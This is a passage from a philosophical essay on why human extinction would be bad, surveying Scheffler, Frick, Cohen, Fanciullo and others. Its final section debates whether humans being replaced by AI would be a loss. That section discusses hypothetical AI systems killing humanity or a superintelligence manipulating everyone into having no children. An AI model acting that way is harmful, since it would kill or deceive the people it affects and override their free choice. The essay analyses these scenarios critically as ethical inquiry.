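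Scheffler himself allows some exceptions. People would want relief from severe pain as much as ever, and they would probably still value their friends. Monopoly players would also still aim to put hotels on the board, because that aim never mattered outside the game.

### Would people despair, and should they?

In another review of the book, also titled *Death and the Afterlife*, Lerner (2015) complains that Scheffler cites no psychological research. A novel is indeed weak evidence of how billions of people would behave. Lerner expects that people would turn to religion and hope for a miracle, and so doubts that they would despair at all.

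Even if they did despair, they might be making a mistake. Scheffler distinguishes three claims: that things would matter less *to* people without successors, that those things would really be less valuable, and that people would have less reason to care about them. The conjecture directly supports only the first. But he thinks that people with these attitudes also accept the other two. To show this, he imagines a drug that would make the last generation believe, falsely, that humanity would continue. Before taking it, they would expect the drug to deceive them about the value of their work, not to restore that value.

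According to John Cottingham's review, *Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf accepts that the news would unsettle people at first but objects that they should eventually "snap out of it", since they would still have time to create beautiful things, gain wisdom and help one another. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018), Travis Timmerman similarly argues that people might find enough other meaningful projects to make up for those they had lost, although they would still be right to regret that nobody would come after them.

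Scheffler grants that people in the infertile world might be wrong to lose confidence in intellectual work. He is unsure about a historian who abandons his research on Bulgarian military history. He is much more confident that cancer researchers would be right to lose confidence in their search for a cure. Wolf's advice does not help there, because even if a researcher finds something else to do, her original project has still failed. So even if people would recover their spirits, a moderate version of Scheffler's claim holds, which is that the last generation would lose many projects that depend on successors and be left with the rest.

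Scheffler's claim that people care more about strangers than about their own survival is harder to defend. Johnston objects that a condition for valuing things need not matter more than the things themselves, or else the Big Bang would matter more than one's children. Scheffler anticipates a similar objection about oxygen, and answers that people also care about humanity's survival for its own sake and would regard its end as a *reason* for other things to matter less. This distinguishes humanity from oxygen, but it doesn't show that people care more about humanity than about those they love. Johnston suggests a fairer test, in which everyone you love is in a prison that a bomb will destroy within the hour. You can save them, but humanity will then end after they have all died of old age. Many people would find that choice very difficult.

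Scheffler's test is a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only person on Earth. He would choose to die sooner, but mainly because he thinks a solitary life would have almost nothing of value in it. Kolodny proposed a better version, in which you live to old age among other people and humanity dies out when you die. Anyone who would still rather die sooner is giving up years of life for humanity's future, not just to avoid being alone.

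### The four reasons

In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) develops these reactions into four kinds of reason for wanting humanity to continue and do well. *Reasons of interest* arise because many of our activities are more worthwhile if other people will carry them on or benefit from them. *Reasons of love* arise because many people love humanity itself and would grieve at its end even if their own projects were unaffected. *Reasons of valuation* concern the other things people want to last, such as singing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness, all of which would disappear with humanity. *Reasons of reciprocity* arise because future people depend on us for their existence and the state of the planet, and we depend on them for the value of much that we do.

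None of these reasons requires the total view. Meijers and Wolters (2020) explain in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* that Scheffler denies that a thing's value is by itself a reason to make more of it. People have reason to preserve what they already value, and they value a continuing chain of generations in which people flourish. The number of people in each generation may therefore not matter. Suppose that either one billion or ten billion people could live at a time, for equally long and equally well. On the total view, the larger future is ten times as good, but Scheffler's reasons don't clearly favor it. They also give no one a reason to fill other galaxies with happy minds.

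This also lets Scheffler avoid the repugnant conclusion and the other puzzles about population size. Meijers and Wolters suspect that he still ranks outcomes to some extent, because he plainly thinks a world in which humanity flourishes is better than one in which it does not. But such a ranking could be very simple, and it need not imply that a population twice as large is twice as good.

Scheffler writes that what matters is the continuation of a causal chain of generations. Crocker (2021) argues that people should care for the same reasons even if the generations were linked in very unfamiliar ways. Suppose everyone died and, a thousand years later, machines raised children from frozen embryos and taught them the old languages and music. The chain would have an enormous gap, but much of what people wanted to preserve would survive.

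### Self-interest, love and attitude

Scheffler presented the conjecture as evidence that people are less selfish than they suppose. Wolf and Frankfurt point out that wanting one's own life to keep its meaning is self-regarding. According to Johnston's review, Scheffler replies that the word "egoism" matters little, because people would still be surprisingly vulnerable to the fate of strangers.

The claim about what living people would lose matters more when it is used to give them a self-interested reason to prevent extinction. Greaves, in her review of *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, finds it somewhat grotesque to protect quadrillions of future people so that one can feel better about one's own life while hanging out the laundry. Scheffler rejects that reading, saying that people have an interest in humanity's survival partly because future generations already matter to them. Greaves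 replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing of their own. Utilitarians already hold that future people matter, and if Scheffler means only that they matter *to us*, he has described what people care about without showing that they ought to care about it.

This objection leaves out reasons that come from love, such as a father's reasons to protect his daughter. These reasons are neither selfish nor a conclusion about how to maximise the good, and he doesn't have to prove that she deserves love more than other children do. Scheffler can say that people who love humanity have reasons of the same kind, but he still has little to say to somebody who does not love it.

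Frankfurt suggests that people's desire for humanity to continue may reflect little more than natural selection. Scheffler had already answered a similar point in his lectures, where he argued that an evolutionary explanation of parental love wouldn't show that it was not really love. Still, if the badness of extinction depends on attitudes, a generation that had gradually lost all interest in posterity and lived only for pleasures that needed no successors might have nothing to regret. Scheffler's drug example shows why people who care now would not welcome that change, but the indifferent generation would not miss what it had stopped wanting. Scheffler accepts some weaker reasons that don't depend on attachment. Whether humanity has a value of its own that could support them is a separate question.

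Meijers and Wolters raise a further doubt about how much these non-moral reasons can achieve. People in rich countries may have reasons of their own to want less global poverty, but those are trivial beside the suffering of the poor. They also suggest a way to make Scheffler's reasons more demanding. If justice requires us to protect one another's ability to lead a worthwhile life, and people need successors to lead one, then we may owe it to our contemporaries to ensure that there are successors.

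That would help a contractualist explain why making everyone infertile would be worse than sterilising a single town. The townspeople would lose the chance to have children, but a cancer researcher among them could still expect her work to benefit later generations. If everyone were infertile, she would lose that expectation too, and so would people who never wanted children.

### Why the date of the end should matter

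In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that it makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint whether extinction comes sooner or later, because some generation has to be the last and postponing extinction only passes the misfortune on to another. But Lenman thinks each generation has good reasons to want successors, much as a couple may want children and grieve if they cannot have them. Other reasons can outweigh these, for instance if the successors would suffer badly.

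Handfield argues in *A good exit* that each postponement of extinction benefits one generation without harming the next. Suppose that humanity could end with the Greens or continue for one more generation, the Blues. If it continues, the Greens are better off because someone will take up their projects. The Blues suffer the misfortune of being last, but postponement hasn't made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. This reasoning would favour postponement even if the Blues' lives were wretched, so Handfield adds that impartial reasons could sometimes favour an earlier end. He expects that some distant generation will have to choose between those reasons and its own attachments.

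Scheffler has more difficulty explaining why humanity's inevitable end does not already trouble people. He discusses Alvy Singer, a boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will break apart in billions of years. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death. Wolf concludes instead that if homework is worth doing when the end is billions of years away, it is also worth doing when the end is eighty years away. Scheffler speculates that people don't know how to relate such long periods to their daily concerns, but Lerner quotes him as admitting in the book that he has no solution.

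Johnston argues that a strict version of the dependence would make the value of human life a Ponzi scheme. If a life can be worthwhile only when worthwhile lives follow it, then the last generation's lives are not worthwhile. Their parents' lives are then not worthwhile either, and so on back to the first humans.

We can avoid this if successors add to the value of a life without being essential to it. Suppose the last generation's lives lose 40 per cent of their value, and the loss halves with each generation further back. The last generation's parents lose 20 per cent, their grandparents 10 per cent, and people ten generations earlier about 0.04 per cent. Nobody's life becomes worthless, and Alvy has no excuse. This also fits Handfield's remark that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, his projects would be damaged much more than Plato's.

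But if the loss fades so quickly, people today lose almost nothing from an extinction five hundred years away. Johnston raises the same objection to the self-regarding reasons, which may cover only the next few generations. Reasons of love and valuation can extend further into the future, because someone who loves humanity may want it to last indefinitely. Anyone who cares about future people also has a reason to be concerned, since those alive near the end will suffer the larger losses. Scheffler's account can therefore support concern about distant extinction, but very little of that support comes from the effect on our own lives.

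### The three test situations

In the *sudden death* case, nobody has time to despair. If Scheffler is right that the value of some activities depends on the actual future, the victims still lose more than their remaining years, because their unfinished work will never help anyone. The same is true of the work of cancer researchers who died shortly before the catastrophe.

In the *99 or 100 per cent* case, 80 million survivors could continue the chain of generations, and killing them would end it. Scheffler's reasons therefore support Parfit's view that this last step involves a special loss, even if we don't count the lives that would have followed. They do not settle whether that loss is greater than the loss from the first 7.9 billion deaths, which would include most of the people anyone loves and destroy many communities and traditions.

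*Universal childlessness* is like the infertile world, except that everyone consents to having no children. In Glover's example, everyone who takes the pill has a wellbeing of 10, compared with 8 if many people refuse. If the figure of 10 leaves out the loss of successors, and that loss would lower each person's wellbeing by more than 2, then even the people who take the pill end up worse off than if many had refused. But people who freely choose childlessness may care less about posterity than the characters in James's novel do. If they have no projects that need successors and no particular love of humanity, Scheffler's reasons give them little ground for regret.

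## Humanity as valuable in itself

On Scheffler's account, a generation that had lost all interest in posterity would have little to regret in being the last. Johann Frick's account implies that such a generation would be overlooking something valuable. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he compares two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The second, which he prefers, is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. On that view, the right response to humanity's value is to try to sustain it, much as the right response to a great painting's value is to try to preserve it.

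### Why Frick rejects the appeal to extra lives

Frick thinks our reasons to make people happy depend on whether those people exist. In other work he compares this with promising. Anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, parents have strong reasons to give their child a good life, but the good life a child would have is not a reason to create the child.

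He also argues that the appeal to extra lives treats time wrongly. If 10 billion people lived in each of the next thousand centuries, there would be 10 trillion people in all. On the total view, this would be no better than 10 trillion equally happy people living in a single century, followed by extinction. But people who want humanity to survive usually want it to last a long time. Frick wants a reason to prolong humanity that is not also a reason to increase its numbers.

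He finds humanity's value in its unique capacities, including language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. As Finneron-Burns explains in *‘Humanity’*, he holds that people can cherish and protect something with this kind of value without wanting more of it. Her example is the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to preserve without wanting anyone to build another. Humanity's final value is therefore a reason to want it to have a long future, but not a reason to fill the galaxy with people.

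Handfield doubts that it is good in itself for a species to last longer. He compares a population the size of a great city, which dies out quickly, with one the size of a town, which lasts much longer. Suppose the first has 8 million people for 1,000 years, the second has 200,000 for 40,000 years, and people live equally well in both. Both then contain the same number of years of life, and Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He accepts that a long human life may be better than a short one containing just as many good things, but he agrees with Lenman that a species has no natural lifespan and so cannot die young.

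Handfield grants that it is hard to argue about such judgements without assuming the answer. His example shows how much Frick's view depends on people sharing the sense that survival matters apart from how well individuals live, though it doesn't refute that view.

Frick compares humanity with wonders of nature, but this comparison could count against his argument. If other species also have final value, humans threaten much of what is valuable, and Handfield, following Lenman, notes that biodiversity would do better without humans. Frick can reply that humanity's value comes from capacities that other species lack, but he would still have to explain why these matter enough to justify the damage.

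### How many people humanity needs

Preserving the Sphinx doesn't require making another one, but preserving humanity requires new people because existing people die. Finneron-Burns therefore suggests that humanity is more like a forest. Someone who values a forest need not want more forests, but they must want new trees, because the forest would eventually disappear without them. If valuing humans gave us no reason to create more of them, we could respect everyone's value and still let the species end. Frick told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

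So there must be enough people to keep humanity going, but it is hard to say how many. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. The species still exists, but she suspects most people would ask what the point was. Frick describes a series of generations that each start from scratch, not knowing that anyone lived before them. He thinks that the species would survive but that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost.

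These cases suggest that humanity's final value requires a population large enough to maintain languages, sciences and arts and to remember its past. That might take several million people, or many more. Beyond that number, final value gives no reason to add people, so a world of 100 million could have as much of it as a world of 10 billion.

### Conserving what already exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Someone with this bias would not demolish an old cathedral to make room for a slightly finer one. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the collection containing the essay, lists three grounds for the bias. A thing may matter because of its relationship to particular people, because it is the particular valuable thing it is,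 or because we should accept some things as given instead of reshaping them. Cohen's essay is mostly about the second ground, which is also closest to Frick's view because it does not depend on anyone's attachment.

Handfield considers extending this attitude to human languages, practices and artefacts, and to human biology. He points out that a conservative has a reason to save an existing thing from destruction however old it is and however long it will last, which differs from thinking that longer is better. But Cohen accepts that other considerations can outweigh this reason, and Handfield expects that they will in the distant future, when conditions for human life become hopeless.

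A critic may suspect that Cohen has turned affection into a principle, since people's unwillingness to exchange their friends for better ones may only reflect love for the friends they have. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three ways of justifying the bias, finds problems with two, and suggests that the third, object-affecting conservatism, avoids them. On this view, roughly, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, whereas a replacement that never exists loses nothing. If this makes sense for humanity, extinction could be bad for humanity even when it is bad for no individual human. But it is much less clear that a species can have interests than that a person can.

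Conservatism also adds little when nothing would replace humanity, because anyone who thinks humanity is valuable would regret losing it anyway. Cohen's bias makes a difference mainly when something better would take humanity's place.

### Debts to the past and unfinished work

Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong earlier people who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. On their account, people who accept the benefits of such a sacrifice have a duty to make good use of them.

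In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) replies that "realising the benefits of a sacrifice" is ambiguous. Suppose a soldier died in 1944 so that his grandchildren could live in freedom. If they did, he achieved what he died for, even if they have no descendants. Ending humanity would waste part of his sacrifice only if he also died for people who might never be born, and only if existing would benefit them. Finneron-Burns argues that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that existence is such a benefit. It is also doubtful how far the hopes of the dead can bind anyone, since many people died for empires that nobody now has a duty to restore.

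Another argument that appeals to the past concerns humanity's unfinished work. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if an exciting story stopped soon, with some of its long endeavours incomplete. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but relativity and quantum mechanics are about a century old. Knutzen thinks we are probably near the beginning of what human culture can achieve, and that extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent further progress.

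This differs from Scheffler's concern with preserving what people already value, because a culture that never changed could satisfy that concern. It is also compatible with denying, as Frick does, that extra happy lives make the world better. Bennett regarded his attitude as a personal preference, and people who do not share it may reasonably ask why an unfinished story is worse than a shorter one. Knutzen's best answer is that knowledge, beauty and friendship make life worth living, and that science can discover over many generations what no single generation could.

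### Moral responsibility and its rarity

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), held that our first duty is to ensure that human beings continue to exist. He argued that only humans can take responsibility, so responsibility would disappear if they did. He thought we do not owe this duty to particular future people, who may never exist. He also thought that nobody may gamble with the whole of humanity, so he would have rejected Bostrom's launch at a risk of 18.6 per cent, no matter how much longer the survivors would live.

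It is hard to explain why beings that can have duties have a duty to ensure that such beings always exist. A town needs a fire brigade because it has fires, but it has no reason to start fires to keep the brigade going. Knutzen makes a similar point about justice. Feeding the hungry is more urgent than sending a probe into space, but it is not a reason for people to exist in the first place, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be. Jonas could answer that other living things also have value, and that only humans can take responsibility for protecting them. But his argument would then depend on whether humans protect more than they destroy, and their record so far is poor.

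In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) that Finneron-Burns quotes, Toby Ord writes that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If they die out, nothing we know of will be left to push the world towards what is best or just. If there are no other moral agents anywhere, human extinction would remove morality from the universe.

Nobody knows whether that is so. If rarity matters in itself, discovering a thriving civilisation in a distant galaxy should make human extinction seem much less bad, but many people would find little consolation in that. Rarity also makes a thing precious only if the thing is good for some other reason, since nobody would protect a uniquely horrible disease because it is unique. So the argument first needs a reason to value moral agents, such as Frick's, and the possibility that humans are the only ones can then make their survival more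 important.

### Lives that are bad for the people who live them

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to every view that gives humanity's survival some value beyond the wellbeing of future people. He argues that this extra value will sometimes conflict with their wellbeing, and that there is no principled way to settle the conflict. He prefers to count only wellbeing, as the total view does.

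Fanciullo begins with a future in which everyone is miserable and there is no chance of improvement. It would clearly be better if humanity died out gradually, without early deaths. The same seems true if every life is barely not worth living. If every life is barely worth living, survival seems better. He then considers a long series of futures between these last two, each of which turns one more slightly bad life into a slightly good one, and asks at what point survival becomes better than extinction.

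Suppose that there will be 10 million future lives, each worth either 1 or −1, and that humanity's survival has an extra value of F. If g of the lives are good, the future is worth

F + g − (10,000,000 − g) = F + 2g − 10,000,000.

If F is zero, survival is better than extinction when more than 5 million lives are good. If F is 1 million, survival is better when more than 4.5 million are good. Humanity's value would then justify a future with almost a million more bad lives than good ones. Fanciullo objects that we have no reason to choose 1 million for F rather than 1,000 or 5 million.

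A defender might say that some of these futures are only roughly equal to extinction. Einstein and Bach, for instance, may have been roughly equal geniuses, since one more paper would not have made Einstein the greater. But a future containing only bad lives is presumably worse than extinction, so rough equality must end at some point in the series. Fanciullo thinks any choice of this point would be just as arbitrary.

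The other option is that humanity has final value only when it flourishes. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. He also suggests that if our nearer descendants' lives would not be worth living, the reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". This makes his view less demanding than the total view. Suppose that after a nuclear war, three generations would have to live in misery underground before their descendants could prosper for a million years. On the total view, the later happiness would easily justify the earlier misery, but Frick's remark suggests that humanity's final value would not.

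If negative total wellbeing cancels humanity's value, F disappears as soon as bad lives outnumber good ones in the example. Fanciullo objects that F would then determine whether survival was better than extinction only when the good and bad lives balanced exactly. He concludes that humanity's supposedly great value would make only as much difference as one slightly good life.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because it also matters how much better survival is. Suppose that 5,000,001 of the lives are good. If only wellbeing counts, survival is better than extinction by 2. If F is 1 million, survival is better by 1,000,002, and living people have reason to give up far more to secure it. The real weakness of the cancelling view is that a tiny change in wellbeing can make a huge difference to the value of survival. If two of the good lives were slightly bad instead, total wellbeing would be −2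 and F would no longer count at all.

A defender can avoid the drop by letting humanity's value shrink gradually as its members fare worse, like the value of a forest as more of its trees become sick. The exact scale would still be partly arbitrary, but anyone who values art or knowledge as well as happiness faces the same difficulty, and few people conclude that only happiness matters. Fanciullo's own view faces it too, since it requires judging which lives are barely worth living. He admits that he hasn't shown that humanity lacks extra value, and that there may be a correct answer nobody can identify. His argument is a good reason to distrust confident claims about how much humanity's value can outweigh, but a weaker reason to think humanity has no such value.

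Frick cannot answer Fanciullo by making humanity's value very small, because of Beard and Kaczmarek's objection about miserable lives. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century, and one in a thousand has a life that is not worth living. Humanity's final value must then outweigh 10 million bad lives every century, without counting the happiness of everyone else.

### A good ending

However valuable humanity is, it cannot last for ever. Handfield compares its end with a person's death, which harms them only if they would otherwise have had something better. Similarly, he thinks we should compare an early end to humanity with a later end, rather than with lasting for ever.

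Surviving as long as possible is not necessarily best if humanity's final value depends on its flourishing. If humanity could survive for another thousand years after conditions became permanently wretched, Frick's reason to sustain it would be weak or absent, and the suffering would be a reason not to continue. Humanity might end well if people saw this coming and chose to have no more children, and the last of them lived in reasonable comfort.

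Handfield also considers the view that what matters is the highest level of achievement humanity reaches. On this view, we would have a reason to continue only while we might still surpass earlier generations. The philosopher Thomas Hurka goes further, suggesting that later, lesser achievements can spoil earlier ones. He thinks that Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick. Many boxers would have been proud of those performances, but they were far below Ali's best. By the same reasoning, it might be better for humanity to end at its height than after a long decline.

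Handfield does not find this view especially plausible, and it seems even less plausible when we consider the people who would live during the decline. They might have happy lives and good friends even if their best composers never equalled Bach. It would also be hard to know whether the decline was permanent. A historian in sixth-century Rome might have thought that civilisation's best days were over.

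### The three test situations

In the *sudden death* case, eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and the world also loses whatever final value humanity has. The loss of that value, unlike a contractualist's complaint, is the same whether a murderer or an unstoppable asteroid kills everyone. It also doesn't grow with the number of people who would have lived in the future.

In the *99 or 100 per cent* case, 80 million survivors could probably keep languages, sciences and arts alive. If so, humanity would keep its final value after the first 7.9 billion deaths and lose it only with the last 80 million. Frick can therefore agree with Parfit that killing the survivors would involve a special loss, without appealing to the happiness of 10¹⁶ future people. But he gives no way to tell whether this loss is greater than the first 7.9 billion deaths. Someone who follows Cohen will also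 mourn the many particular languages and traditions that the smaller catastrophe would destroy. And if the survivors could never rise above bare subsistence, most of what Frick values in humanity might already be gone.

*Universal childlessness* would usually be a serious loss on Frick's view, even if everyone agreed to it and nobody had a complaint. Kaczmarek and Beard would add that it wrongs the dead, and Jonas denied that humanity has any right to end itself. But Frick's reason for continuing humanity must be weighed against people's freedom to decide whether to become parents. While there are billions of people, humanity does not need any particular couple's child. If only a few thousand people remained, each birth would matter much more, but forcing anyone to have a child would be no less objectionable. In *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?*, Palazzi (2014) argues that it is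 possible to construct a moral view that permits some extinctions of this kind, though he tentatively defends an approach that would count against a premature one. If only wretched lives lay ahead, humanity's value in itself would give people little or no reason to have children.

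## Replacement of humans by AI

Cohen's preference for keeping valuable things matters most when something better might replace them, and AI could make such replacement a practical question. Suppose humans die out and AI systems go on to build a civilisation spread over many stars. The human species would end but civilisation would continue, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would end both.

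Cases in which AI systems replace humans can differ in what the AI systems feel, if anything, and in how humans died out. The AI systems may feel nothing, or they may be sentient, meaning that some of their experiences feel good or bad to them. If they are sentient, they may live very well or be miserable. The AI systems may have killed the humans, or humans may have dwindled because they chose to have no more children.

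It can be hard to tell whether people chose extinction freely. In an article on superintelligence whose goals conflict with human values, Torres imagines a system that persuades everyone to accept Benatar's argument against having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would have no objection if the system used good arguments and coerced nobody. But Torres also supposes that the system is superhumanly good at manipulating people. People who stopped having children because a machine had learned to exploit their fears would not have chosen freely, even if they believed they had.

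### Whether the value of the future would be lost

Greaves thinks human extinction could be a catastrophe even from an impartial point of view, because humans have an unusually high capacity for wellbeing compared with other animals and are intelligent enough to raise their own living standards and perhaps settle other planets. If AI systems had both features and took over, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from that point of view. She therefore suggests that, if existential catastrophe is defined in terms of extinction alone, the best definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

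The word "sentient" is an important addition. Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted in LessWrong's *Existential risk*, mentions only intelligent life. The same entry lists an unfriendly AI among the things that could suddenly extinguish such life, but an AI able to defeat humanity would itself be intelligent and would come from Earth. If that AI felt nothing, intelligent life would still exist, so the disaster would have to lie in the lost potential of intelligent life.

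Greaves adds that the AI systems in charge need not be sentient themselves. They might create large numbers of other beings with excellent lives, which, on the total view, would be enough to make up for human extinction. Aliens thriving in another galaxy would not make up for it, because they would exist whether or not life on Earth survived.

Bostrom takes a similar view in *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013). He does not use "humanity" to mean the biological species, and he writes that people replacing themselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if the machines' quality of life were far inferior to ours.

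If there were as many AI successors as there would have been future humans, and they lived equally well, the only loss on the total view would be to the people who died early. That loss is so small compared with 10¹⁶ future lives that a tiny improvement in those lives would outweigh it.

### Barnett on delaying AI

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett draws a practical conclusion from this. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, want to slow AI down for the sake of the long-term future. As Barnett reconstructs it, their usual argument combines Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk matters more than reaching advanced technology sooner with the claim that delaying AI lowers this risk by giving researchers more time to make AI safe.

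Barnett objects that the first step applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid strike might leave nobody to build anything, but after an AI takeover the AI systems would remain, and they might fill the galaxy with lives as valuable as ours. He concludes that the usual argument depends on a preference for the human species as such, which an impartial utilitarian would not share. He still calls extinction a devastating tragedy for the people it would kill. But he adds that if the deaths of living people are what matters, the lives that AI might save through better medicine count too.

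Barnett also compares replacement by AI with the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone dies and is replaced by other people. A critic replied that children share their parents' genes and culture, so they will probably care about many of the same things, whereas AI systems may not. Barnett answered that AI systems learn from human data, and that judging them by "human values" may be as arbitrary as judging everyone by North American values. But learning from human data is weak reassurance, because an AI may learn to understand kindness without caring about it.

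Even an impartial utilitarian needs only a small difference between the two futures to have a strong reason for delay. Let V be the value of a large, flourishing civilisation, whoever builds it. Let h be the probability that humans would achieve one if they kept control, and q the probability that AI systems would achieve one after replacing them. Leaving aside the deaths, the expected loss from replacement is

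(h − q) × V.

If V is 10¹⁶ lives, h is 50 per cent and q is 49 per cent, the expected loss is 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. By Bostrom's reasoning about galaxies, lowering the probability of replacement by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 100,000 years. But if q is 51 per cent, replacement would be better in expectation even if it killed everyone. On the total view, then, whether replacement would be bad depends on how h compares with q, and nobody can judge that with anything like this precision.

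Barnett thinks we should suspend judgement about which future would be better. His critics can point out that we know humans can be happy, but do not know whether AI systems can. If AI systems have a 20 per cent chance of being sentient, and would be as happy as humans if they were, their future has a fifth of the expected value of a human one. But if sentient AI systems would be ten times as happy as humans, their future has twice the expected value.

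How humans died out would also be evidence about what came next. AI systems that had killed eight billion people to achieve their goals would have shown little concern for the welfare of others, and might treat the minds they created no better. If people had come to trust AI systems over several centuries and then dwindled by choice, there would be more reason to hope that the future would go well.

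Barnett admits that a utilitarian could consistently support delay by arguing that AI systems will not be conscious, will suffer, or will care less about wellbeing than humans do. He complains that effective altruists seldom defend these premises. That may be true of many discussions, but Bostrom stated the proviso about quality of life in 2013, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he described a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings. Leaving such a premise unstated does not necessarily show a preference for one's own species.

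Barnett imagines two futures to show how little most people care about the species. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He suspects that most people would prefer the first. They probably would, but this mainly shows that people care about a century of happiness. A better test would give everyone the same hundred years and painless death in both futures, and vary only whether humans or aliens come next.

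### Verdicts on the other grounds

The table compares the total view with the other reasons for thinking extinction bad, assuming that humans freely chose to dwindle and that the last generation lived comfortably.

| Ground | Killed; AI systems flourish | Killed; AI systems feel nothing | Dwindled by choice; AI systems flourish | Dwindled by choice; AI systems feel nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
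| Total view | Possibly better than survival | Enormous loss | Possibly better than survival | Enormous loss |
| Present lives | Eight billion early deaths | Eight billion early deaths | No loss | No loss |
| Contractualism | Wrongs everyone killed | Wrongs everyone killed | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs nobody |
| Attachment | Early deaths, and some of what people value is lost | Early deaths, and nearly all of it is lost | Some of what people value is lost | Nearly all of it is lost |
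| Final value | Early deaths, and the loss of humanity | Early deaths, and the loss of humanity | The loss of humanity | The loss of humanity |

Someone who counts only present lives can ignore the happiness of later AI systems, but must count any sentient AI systems that already exist when the conflict begins. Suppose that eight billion humans share the world with eighty billion happy AI systems, and only one group can survive. Counting every present life equally would favour saving the AI systems. To avoid that conclusion, a person would have to hold that human lives count for more, or that one group may not kill another to save itself.

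On Scanlon's theory, the happiness of beings who did not yet exist could not outweigh the complaint of anyone the AI systems killed. If the AI systems could not respond to reasons, they could not act wrongly, and the victims' complaint would be against the people who built the systems. Those people might also wrong the AI systems, because any that suffered would have a complaint of their own, even if every human had died peacefully of old age.

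Scheffler's reasons apply only partly to replacement by AI, because AI successors could carry on some human projects. A mathematician might be pleased that conscious machines would extend her proofs, but a cancer researcher would have no more patients to cure. People who love humanity would grieve, though some might also care about successors who remembered them. Crocker allowed a thousand-year gap in the chain of generations. Including artificial minds that had grown up with human books and music would be a bigger step, though not an absurd one. If the successors felt nothing, they might still compose songs, but nobody would enjoy them.

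AI systems might also have the capacities that Frick values in humanity. On his view, replacing humans with them would still be a loss, because he doesn't only value there being somebody with those capacities. He values humanity itself, rather as people value a particular painting even if a better one could replace it. Cohen's conservatism also counts replacement as a loss, but his followers still have to decide how much better the successors would have to be to justify it.

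### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, believes the total view has become dangerous because of who holds it. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he argues that many people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean that way, and that they might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful machines.

Hendrycks starts from the "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much pleasure from resources that utilitarians should apparently give it everything. AI systems might actually be like that. According to Hendrycks, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such systems "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise in which they get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. He thinks utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AI would still almost certainly choose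 AI.

The compromise reserves only 0.01 per cent of the future for humans, but if the whole future is worth 10¹⁶ lives, that share is worth 10¹² lives on the total view, more than a hundred times the present population. If AI systems could get far more happiness from that share than humans could, a strict total utilitarian would want them to have it too. Hendrycks is therefore right that reserving a share for humans requires some further reason, such as doubt about total utilitarianism or a wish to cooperate with people who reject it.

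Hendrycks's evidence about what employees believe is mostly indirect. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5 per cent or so accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, not survey results. Hendrycks also treats the first group as utilitarians, although someone could think AI will be morally superior without being one.

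He then lists personal connections between AI companies and effective altruism, above all at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such connections show that effective altruists have influence, but not that any of them would accept extinction, and Hendrycks allows that perhaps none would. (He has himself advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, though Time reported in 2023 that he held no equity in it and took a salary of $1 a year.)

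The most direct evidence concerns accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that AI could displace humans from existence and that "we should not resist succession". It also reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". The researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (openparliament.ca). Hendrycks has less direct evidence about utilitarians, but he considers them more dangerous than accelerationists because he thinks they are more common among leaders and because their view sounds compassionate.

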